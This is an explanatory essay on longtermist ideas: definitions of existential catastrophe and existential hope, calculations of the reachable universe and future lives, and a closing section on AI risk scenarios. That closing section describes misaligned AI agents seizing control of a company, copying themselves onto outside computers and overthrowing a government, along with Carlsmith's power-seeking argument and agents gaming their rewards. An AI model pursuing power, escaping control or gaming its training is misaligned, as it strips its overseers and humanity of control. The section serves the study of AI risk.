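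Higher-level theories do better, because they can give a fair coin a one-half chance of landing heads regardless of the physics of its atoms. In the same sense, President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which should determine the chance that civilisation recovers, so Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities.

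### Ord's return to "potential"

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the older language, five years after he helped write the expected-value definition. The book defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and distinguishes three kinds: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

Ord's definition includes cases in which some remote chance of recovery remains. He leaves the threshold vague, but says that nearly all of humanity's potential must be gone. Convergence Analysis proposes making this explicit by adding "the vast majority" of humanity's potential to the definition, and calling a smaller lasting loss a trajectory change.

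A dystopia of this kind need not involve any visible disaster. Ord's examples include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, and one that never recognises some serious form of harm. Most inhabitants of such a world might approve of it. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that it might not meet the usual tests for a global catastrophe, such as ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage.

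Ord understands potential in terms of all the futures that remain open to humanity, and he deliberately doesn't say how this set determines the amount of potential. In *If now isn't the most influential time ever, when is?*, a review of the book, Maheshwari points out that the set includes terrible futures as well as good ones. Extinction would also prevent centuries of war and genocide, and it seems odd to count that among the reasons extinction is bad. Maheshwari suggests either restricting potential to good futures or saying that extinction is bad because it prevents humanity from fulfilling its positive potential. Both changes require a way to tell good futures from bad ones, so they too depend on a value judgement.

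Greaves considers three ways to measure potential. She tests them on a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", which is much like the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord used against Bostrom. In this case, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it.

On one reading, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. The takeover does not reduce potential in this sense, because the escape hatch keeps the best future possible. Hardly anything could reduce it, since even after extinction there is a minuscule chance that random quantum fluctuations would reassemble humanity atom by atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would avoid this result, but a realistic possibility is one that is probable enough. Once probabilities matter, it is hard to justify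 counting everything above some cut-off equally and everything below it as nothing.

Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity took the best possible course of action, a reading Ord discusses in a note. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are disasters because people will not act well. For example, most dictatorships would fall if every soldier and official disobeyed at once, so on this reading they leave humanity's potential largely intact, however unlikely such mass disobedience is.

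The remaining reading is that potential means expected value. If a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 1, the takeover leaves an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. If expected value was 60 beforehand, about 97 per cent of it has gone. This is the right verdict. Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential are equivalent to the 2015 definition once we understand "potential" properly. She thinks it would be less confusing to use expected value from the start.

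That conclusion seems right for classifying events. But the word "potential" also distinguishes a civilisation that has lost its options from one that still has them but will probably never use them. Expected value does not capture this difference, because both civilisations have poor prospects. In the second case, persuading people to act differently could still greatly improve the civilisation's future.

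In correspondence with Greaves, Ord and Cotton-Barratt have suggested that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages. One possible reason is that scientists often avoid evaluative language and might discuss existential risk more readily without it. Greaves is not convinced, since researchers can choose which events to study based on their values, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, and then analyse those events in neutral terms.

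### Whether the loss must be permanent

Bostrom and Ord both require the damage to be permanent, but the 2015 definition does not. Greaves shows why this might matter with a case she admits is unrealistic, called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In this century, a powerful sadist creates more people than the expected number who will live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

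A brief event with enough victims causes as great a loss of expected value as extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition. Greaves would exclude it because the realistic dangers all lower the value of the whole future, and a narrower definition keeps attention on those. Her preferred definition therefore requires the loss of expected value to be permanent as well as large.

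In one sense every loss is permanent, since it will always be true that, for example, the sadist made history much worse. Greaves therefore looks at the value of the future from each later date onwards. From 2200 onwards, the future is as good as it would have been without the sadist, so that loss is temporary. Under the dictatorship with a small chance of ending, the outlook for every later period is worse from the moment of the takeover. That loss should therefore count as permanent even though the regime might fall, as long as we judge permanence by expectations at the time.

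The sadist's crime is just as bad if it is excluded from the category, and anyone deciding what to prevent would have as much reason to stop it as to stop extinction. People who worry most about suffering therefore use a separate term, suffering risks or s-risks, for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reports an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might say humanity has fulfilled its potential.

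The permanence condition could also affect how we classify extinction. In a forum commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo argues that another intelligent species might evolve if humans died out. Grilo estimates only about a 0.05 per cent chance that a repeat of the mass extinction of 66 million years ago would be existential. The estimate treats the arrival of a new intelligent species as a random event that takes 132 million years on average, and assumes there are a billion years in which it could happen.

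That average is hard to defend. Intelligence evolved within 66 million years of the last mass extinction, but this is weak evidence about the odds, because we could only be discussing the question on a planet where intelligence evolved. Hanson's reasoning about improbable steps implies that the true average could be far longer than the life of the Earth. Grilo also makes an exception for extinction caused by advanced AI.

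### Why AI can look like a risk or a hope

Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the expected value before it. She adds the industrial revolution to the earlier historical candidates. Her examples of possible future eucatastrophes are settling space, enhancing human abilities and developing "friendly" advanced AI.

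She then uses a simple model to relate eucatastrophes to catastrophes. Let *S* be an achievement that would make the future much better, where a future without *S* would still be much better than extinction. If the chance of *S* is moderate, expected value rises greatly with success and falls greatly with failure. Anyone who makes *S* more likely then both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

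Suppose *S* is a good transition to advanced AI, worth 100, while a poor transition is worth 10 and extinction 0. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the initial chance of success.

| Initial chance of a good transition | Expected value | Effect of success | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.5 | gains about 5% | loses about 90% |
| 50% | 55 | gains about 82% | loses about 82% |
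| 5% | 14.5 | multiplies value almost sevenfold | loses about 31% |

Someone who initially gives success a 95 per cent chance will see AI mainly as an existential risk, because success is roughly what they expected and only failure would change much. Someone who starts at 5 per cent already expects a poor outcome, so failure would be a modest disappointment and success a eucatastrophe. The two may agree completely about how good each outcome would be.

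With these values, failure removes at least half of expected value if the initial chance of success is above about 11 per cent, and success at least doubles expected value if that chance is below about 44 per cent. Between about 11 and 44 per cent, AI is both an existential risk and an existential hope, even on a strict reading of the definitions.

The two people should also agree on the value of raising the chance of success, since each percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value whether the chance was 5 per cent or 95 per cent. The effort or money needed to gain that point may differ greatly, but we can't infer this from whether AI is called a risk or a hope.

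If failure means extinction, it destroys all the value at stake, so it is always a catastrophe, whatever the initial odds. Success, however, multiplies expected value by twenty for someone who initially put its chance at 5 per cent, and adds only about 5 per cent for someone who put it at 95 per cent. A pessimist might therefore hesitate to call failure a catastrophe mainly when people survive but the future falls far short of what was possible.

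This model is also relevant to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's suggestion that preparing the world for whatever comes increases existential hope. Greaves finds the connection obscure, since preparation could help people avert a catastrophe as easily as seize a great opportunity.

Cotton-Barratt's own examples support Greaves. The forum post *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause* proposes working towards governments that pay more attention to the long term, and towards a society in which people normally care about avoiding suffering. Both goals are valuable largely because they make bad events less likely. The post adds that the benefit of such governments might come from lower existential risk, and the benefit of the change in values from a lower chance of vast suffering. Greaves leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

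### How others have used "existential hope"

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post warned that "existential hope" sounded like the opposite of existential despair rather than existential risk. Cotton-Barratt said he hadn't noticed this, and explained that English has no word for the chance of something good. Earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", but he had been told that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. Other readers proposed "existential opportunity" and "existential dream".

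Many people have since used the phrase in the way the reader feared. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, started the website ExistentialHope.com. Moore (2018) wrote that the site was named for the 2015 paper and was intended to break a "cycle of pessimism and paralysis" by asking people to imagine good futures clearly. When the institute rebuilt the site, its *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* contrasted existential hope with "existential angst". In the Existential Hope programme's newsletter, *What if the future could actually be good?* calls existential hope a belief that we can build a future in which humanity flourishes.

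People can become more hopeful without a good future becoming more likely, and the reverse is also true. In the 2015 sense, a person who gives AI a 5 per cent chance of going well has more to hope for than a person who gives it 95 per cent, because the possible gain is much larger, yet few people would call the first person hopeful.

The programme still uses the term in a sense close to its original 2015 meaning, though. The announcement for *Existential Hope Day*, where Ord spoke, asked what people could do to raise the chances of a really good outcome instead of mere survival.

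Some of the programme's work on AI also describes specific outcomes that people could aim for. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two scenarios for 2035. In one, society relies on powerful, controllable AI tools with little ability to act on their own. In the other, progress is decentralised and favours defensive technologies. The programme published forecasting questions about milestones on each path, which at least lets people ask how likely these futures are. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, in its grant notice *Foresight Institute*, recommended $485,000 to expand the programme.

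SJ Beard, a philosopher who spent a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gave "existential hope" another meaning in the book *Existential Hope* (2025). In a CSER talk description, it is the possibility that humanity can foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call much of this reducing existential risk. Cherry (2025) writes in *Book review* that Beard's hope differs from optimism and grows out of courage, curiosity and compassion.

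Beard is also wary of aiming for an enormous gain. According to the summary of Foresight Institute's *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, a podcast episode with Beard, pursuing a "happy ever after" might be dangerous, and improving the world one generation at a time seems less likely to backfire. Many small improvements could add up to a large increase in expected value without any of them being a eucatastrophe, and Beard's advice does not depend on one occurring.

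The anthropologist Beth Singler moves furthest from the 2015 definition. Singler pairs existential hope with existential despair, as the forum reader had predicted, and studied both as attitudes among people who think about AI. The example of hope is a conference in Britain where transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limitations, discussed ending suffering and moving beyond the Earth. The example of despair comes from LessWrong, where one member imagined a future superintelligence that punishes anyone who knew it might exist but did not help build it.

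Singler argues that anxiety lies behind both attitudes. The conference speakers' hopes reflected their unhappiness with present human life, and their visions of perfected bodies and escape from death resembled religious accounts of the apocalypse. This claim is about why people find such futures attractive, and it could be true however likely or unlikely those futures are.

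## Physical calculation: how much of the universe could be reached and used

Under the 2015 definition, losing access to distant galaxies can be an existential catastrophe in itself, but only if humanity could have reached them. Cosmology gives a fairly precise outer limit on how far anything from Earth could travel. How close a civilisation could come to that limit, and how many lives it could support, depend on machines that nobody has built.

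### The affectable universe

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, dark energy doesn't thin out as space grows, so the expansion becomes exponential in the long run, with the distances between groups of galaxies doubling every 12 billion years.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far anything leaving Earth today could travel. The gaps between galaxies keep widening, so light takes longer and longer to get from one to the next, and eventually the gaps grow faster than light can cross them. Light leaving Earth today would get ever closer to a limit of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now, but would never pass it. No ship or signal could go farther. Ord calls the sphere inside this limit the affectable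 universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, compared with 16.5 billion for the affectable universe. It is larger because its most distant light set out when everything was closer together. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent, of the observable universe's volume.

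The affectable universe is also shrinking. Its radius, about 16.5 billion light years, falls by about one light year each year. A small fractional decrease in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that fraction, so the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. Ord's unrounded estimate is that the affectable universe contains 17.5 billion galaxies, so about three become unreachable every year.

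Ord argues in *The precipice* that delay should be judged by the share of galaxies lost rather than the number, which is three a year, or thousands of stars every second. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a hundred million years about 2 per cent. These losses are small enough to support Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed, which is examined in detail in formal models. The loss reaches 20 per cent only after about a billion years. After about 150 billion years, a civilisation could reach only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies held together by gravity.

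Ships would be slower than light. A ship that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed can travel that fraction of the distance light could, so the volume within its range is proportional to the cube of its speed. At 10 per cent of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies. A ship slower than about 0.2 per cent of light speed could not escape the Milky Way from our position.

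### A design for reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask in *Eternity in six hours* how hard it would be to send a machine to every galaxy within range. They use exploratory engineering, the study of machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. To decide which of these machines are plausible, they assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, including intelligence and self-reproduction, and to automate any task that can be performed.

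The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each new collector provides more power for mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, that a tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that half of the planet is usable.

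Dismantling Mercury would take about 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four because growth is exponential. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's light. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

The swarm powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid or planet and build copies of itself, along with anything else the project needs. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a mass of 30 grams for the replicator, including the AI that runs it. They compare the replicator to an acorn, which can weigh as little as one gram and uses sunlight to build a large structure that makes more acorns. On arrival, the replicator builds a new swarm and sends probes to the other stars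 in its galaxy.

The probe needs a rocket to stop but not to set off. A faster probe needs a better rocket, so Armstrong and Sandberg match each speed to a different engine.

| Launch speed | Engine for stopping | Mass at launch | Greatest distance (light years) | Galaxies reached | Launch time using all the swarm's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
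| 80% | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion design. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.5 billion probes. Each needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, for a total of about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. If the swarm turns a third of that into useful power and the launchers waste half of what they receive, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ joules go into the probes each second. At that rate, supplying the total takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

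The design needs AI for two reasons. A replicator millions of light years from home has to find a landing site, repair itself and build an industry without instructions. Construction also has to be automated, because no human workforce could dismantle a planet in 31 years. The figures therefore describe what a civilisation with advanced AI could reach. A civilisation that gave up AI altogether might have a much smaller endowment.

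Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicating machines to become available within the next few millennia. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think superintelligence could make self-replicating probes available within years.

### Where the design is weakest

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the fission rocket extracts 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel, which they call perhaps their least conservative choice. Existing reactor designs could reach a little over 50 per cent. A less efficient rocket needs far more fuel, because it must also slow down the fuel it hasn't burned yet. At 50 per cent, their equations give a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes for the same 30-gram replicator, over a hundred times the mass at 90 per cent. The launches would then take about two days instead of half an hour.

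Dust could be a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain with a mass of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to survive the longest journey, and round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust along the way. With ten times as much dust, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes.

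They warn that this much dust would make it difficult even to leave the Local Group. But by their own formula, forty probes would still be enough to reach a galaxy 1.3 billion light years away, because in space ten times as dusty a probe meets the same amount of dust in a tenth of the distance. Slower probes would also survive larger grains, and a shield travelling ahead might clear a path.

The 30-gram replicator is the boldest part of the design. The only detailed plan for a self-copying probe that Armstrong and Sandberg cite, published by Robert Freitas in 1980, has a 500-tonne replicator. With that payload, the launches would take the swarm's full output for between 754 and 11,400 years. Six hours is therefore an optimistic figure, but the conclusion that other galaxies are within reach doesn't depend on it, because even 11,400 years is a tiny fraction of the billions of years the journeys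 would take.

The 31-year estimate for Mercury is also uncertain, because it assumes a fully automated mine is already working on the planet and leaves out the time needed to invent, test and deliver it. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) respond to forecasts that Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft will appear a few years after AI automates its own research. They call for harder thinking about what building such a swarm would take. An AI might design the machines quickly and still have to wait for factories, experiments and deliveries. Such delays would have very little effect on the size of the endowment, though they would matter a great deal to people alive today.

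Some limits could matter more. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that it may be impossible to automate everything the project needs, to accelerate large objects to such speeds, or to build machines that still work after such long journeys; nobody has tested a machine for even a thousand years.

### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of how many galaxies humanity could reach range from about a hundred million to 20 billion, mostly because they assume different speeds. Ord's 20 billion is the number that light could reach, while the lowest estimate is for probes launched at half the speed of light.

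The estimates also make different assumptions about slow travel. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, so the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies around them. Ord expects that ships could maintain their average speed by stopping along the way and setting off again at full speed. A probe launched at half the speed of light would reach about 4 billion light years by coasting, whereas a ship that kept up that speed would reach 8.25 billion. Doubling the distance gives access to about eight times as many galaxies.

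The number of galaxies in a given volume is uncertain too. Armstrong and Sandberg start from 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe. Ord uses a more recent estimate of galaxy density, which implies about 400 billion. The total published with that estimate is different because it counts distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, before many of them merged.

Published star counts vary even more than galaxy counts, even though the additional faint galaxies astronomers find are small and add relatively few stars. Bostrom and colleagues give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰, and Ord gives 10²¹ to 10²³ for the affectable universe. These figures reflect different assumptions about travel speed and the number of stars in an average galaxy. The first range implies roughly 10 to 25 billion stars per galaxy, and Ord's implies between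 50 billion and 5 trillion.

### From stars to lives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many human lives the reachable stars could support, first as biological people living on planets and then as minds running on computers. The table shows both calculations, with 10²⁰ stars and each step rounded to a power of ten.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| **Biological lives** | |
| One star in ten has a planet that people could live on | 10¹⁹ planets |
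| Each planet has a billion inhabitants | 10²⁸ people at a time |
| They live for a century each, over a billion years | 10³⁵ lives |
| **Digital lives** | |
| Collectors capture most of a Sun-like star's output | 10²⁶ watts per star |
| Highly efficient computers use that power | 10⁴⁷ operations a second per star |
| The same happens at every star | 10⁶⁷ operations a second |
| The stars shine for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years | 10⁸⁵ operations |
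| A simulated brain needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁷ for a century of experience | 10⁵⁸ lives |

*Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of the book's chapter on what a superintelligence could do, describes the 10⁸⁵ operations as a minimum. Bostrom also meant the biological figure to be a low estimate. Building habitats in space instead of relying on planets would add many more lives.

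Digital minds multiply the total by 10²³ because they would need so little power. Bostrom's figures imply that each would use about a thousandth of a watt, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. The computers would have to operate close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Arbital's assumptions lead to about a thousand times fewer minds per star. Its figure for the computing power available from each star is lower, at 10⁴² operations a second, and this outweighs its lower figure for what a brain needs, 10¹⁶ operations a second.

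Matter could provide far more energy than starlight does. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. However, about 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to collect.

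A civilisation could also wait before using its energy. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and space is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years, the same energy might allow a trillion times as many operations as it would today. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since computers might not work reliably at such low temperatures. He also notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy.

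### Possible lives and expected lives

Bostrom's totals are for lives that could exist if everything went well. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) tries to estimate how many we should expect, allowing for the chance that humanity never reaches those totals. The report begins with four possible limits on where people live.

| Limit of settlement | Biological lives | Digital lives |
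|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| The affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The Earth figure is based on 11 billion lives per century for a million years, an estimate of how long humanity would last if it faced only natural dangers. Newberry admits that human-made risks could shorten this, but argues that they can remove at most a million years, while a civilisation that made itself safe could last for hundreds of millions.

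For the Solar System, Newberry assumes that population grows in line with available energy. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what the Earth receives, enough for 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Over 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries, that comes to 5 × 10²⁶ lives, which Newberry rounds up in the table.

Newberry's largest biological total is ten billion times Bostrom's because Newberry assumes that people in artificial habitats use all of a star's light, while Bostrom assumes that one star in ten supports a billion people. Newberry is more cautious than Bostrom about digital lives, assuming that each mind uses as much power as a human brain and that only 1 per cent of starlight goes to such minds.

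The report is a working draft, and some of its arithmetic is wrong. It gives the Milky Way's capacity as 10²⁵ people, but multiplying the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ by 100 billion stars gives 2 × 10³⁰. Correcting this would raise the biological totals for the two largest scenarios by a factor of about 200,000.

Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰ expected lives, which is surprisingly low compared with the table. A one-in-a-million chance of settling the Milky Way would produce that many, even without digital minds. Newberry also describes a sceptic who gives the Solar System a one in 10,000 chance, rules out anything beyond it, and expects a trillionth of all resources to go to digital minds. Newberry concludes that the sceptic should still expect 10²⁸ lives, but that is more than the 10²⁷ biological lives in the full Solar System scenario, and the stated inputs give only about 10²³. Even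 so, the sceptic should expect a billion times as many lives as in the Earth scenario.

The worry about fanaticism applies to all of these totals, but least to the estimate for Earth, which doesn't depend on space travel or a new kind of mind.

Newberry supports the possibility of digital people with surveys in which most AI researchers expect machines to eventually match human abilities. Those abilities wouldn't necessarily make the machines people in the moral sense, so Newberry considers digital people less likely than human-level AI. A computer might reproduce everything a person does without having any experiences. If that is true of all computers, 10⁵⁸ digital lives would have no more value than recordings.

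Doubt about digital consciousness has a small effect on expected value. Someone who thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that digital minds matter should still expect 10⁴⁶ lives from Bostrom's calculation, far more than the 10³⁵ biological lives. The difference disappears only for someone who is nearly certain that computers can't be conscious, or who refuses to let such small probabilities decide the question.

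### Other civilisations

All these totals assume that no other civilization has claimed the same stars. Bostrom and colleagues state this assumption, and add that the endowment may be an illusion if we live in a computer simulation that ends soon after superintelligence arrives.

Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper partly to show why the absence of visible civilisations is so puzzling. If humans could send probes between galaxies, so could anyone who developed similar technology earlier. A civilisation that launched probes two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. One that launched them five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed could have come from any of 388 million. If the hardest steps of Hanson's Great Filter are already behind us, humanity may have a vast region to itself. But those steps may still be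 ahead of us, or other civilisations may keep out of sight.

An empty sky is weaker evidence against rival civilisations than it seems, because a fast-moving one would give us little warning. In Ord's example, a civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, so its ships are already halfway to the Earth when its first light arrives. At close to light speed, they would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see them coming. Even without visiting the Earth, a rival that starts today up to 33 billion light years away could compete for some of the galaxies we might reach.

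In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) draw conclusions about our future from the Self-Indication Assumption, a controversial principle that we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all possible observers. Under this assumption, a theory is more likely to be true if it implies that many observers are in our situation, living on a young planet in a part of the universe that nobody has settled. If civilisations rarely expand, or expand slowly, more of the universe stays empty and more species like ours can appear in it. The assumption therefore makes it more likely that civilisations at our stage fail to expand and that intergalactic travel is slow.

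The model divides the probability of each possible speed by the cube of that speed. Suppose we start out thinking the maximum practical speed is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of light speed. The adjustment raises the probability of the slower speed to about 99.9 per cent and lowers the average share of the affectable universe we could expect to reach from 36.5 to 0.2 per cent. A thorough search of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would reverse part of this shift.

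The result depends on accepting the Self-Indication Assumption and on being extremely unsure how often civilisations like ours appear. But people who estimate the size of the future can't easily ignore the result, because they often use the same assumption to answer the Doomsday Argument. That argument holds that if humanity had a vast future, we would be improbably early among all the people who ever live, so we should expect fewer people to come. Newberry notes that the assumption exactly cancels this effect, since a larger population also makes it more likely that we exist at all. Someone who relies on this reply should also accept the lower estimates for expansion, at least within Olson and Ord's model.

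### Whether dark energy is constant

The figure of 16.5 billion light years depends on dark energy staying constant, which recent measurements have put in some doubt. In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team announced results from the largest three-dimensional map of the universe yet made. Combined with other data, the map shows signs that dark energy may be weakening, according to Symmetry's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve*.

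Later analyses have not settled whether dark energy is constant or changing. *Model-independent dark energy measurements from DESI DR2 and Planck 2015 data* (Wang and Freese, 2026) combined the DESI map with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and found dark energy consistent with a constant. The deviations were only one to two standard errors, which could easily be chance. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, published an analysis of six years of data in 2026. One of its leaders said that constant and changing dark energy both fit the observations well, "but not perfectly", according to Nordita's *Dark Energy Survey scientists release new analysis of how the universe expands*. The standard model is therefore still a reasonable basis for calculation, but less secure than when Ord used it.

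The effect on the endowment would depend on how dark energy behaves in future. Ord describes the possibilities using the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, called *w*, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. If *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, much as with constant dark energy. Above −1/3, the acceleration stops, and a ship could in principle visit any galaxy given enough time. If *w* stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, which would limit how long a civilisation could last.

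If the hints that dark energy is weakening are right and the trend continues, the endowment could be larger than Ord's figure, though probably still finite. A ship that travelled for long enough might arrive after most matter had decayed, and in a large enough universe it would eventually meet other civilisations.

Whatever dark energy does, the speed of light also limits how fast a civilisation can grow. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, compare this limit with ordinary economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size after 100,000 years. In that time, humanity could not spread beyond the Milky Way and its surroundings. Even if humanity could instantly turn all the matter there into people, each producing a million dollars' worth of goods a year, the annual return on everything it could invest today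 would average only about 0.08 per cent.

In the long run, the matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds that limit. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that people can create only a finite amount of value, even if they care about things other than economic output, because a finite region can hold only a limited amount of information. Their argument leaves open whether twice the resources would be worth twice as much, which is a question for value theory.

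## Scenario analysis: how AI could destroy or secure the long-term future

To use the cosmic endowment well, a civilisation has to survive, keep some control over its machines and put them to good use. Researchers usually explain how AI could help or prevent this by describing a scenario, a chain of causes leading from something like the present to disaster or success. Every step in the chain has to happen for the scenario to play out, so a good way to judge a scenario is to look for its least likely step.

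### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that people did not intend and would not want. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later AI safety at a US government institute, warned in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that such systems could take over. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

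*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sets out a leading version of the argument, made by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
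5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes Christiano's account of how the middle steps might happen. In it, a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. A company that saw trouble coming might still find it hard to stop. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that leading AI companies have poor security, so a company that delayed using a dangerous system might lose it to thieves.

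David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes the third and fourth steps. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. For the argument to work, an AI must care so little about such things that it would permanently disempower humanity to achieve its goals. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

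Training has produced mistaken goals. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

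That refusal is weak evidence, because a dangerous system might also recognise what people would object to and do it anyway. An agent trained with rewards to finish long tasks may also behave differently from a chatbot answering a question. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. The disagreement is largely over whether an AI that understands human values will also act on them. Thorstad is right that a bucket over the head falls far short of a goal worth disempowering humanity for. The behaviour of more recent agents, discussed with the forecasts, is better evidence.

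### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want in order to sell it to them.

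In one scenario, AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and wages fall. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. AI also produces and selects more of what people read and watch. These changes reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not solve the problem.

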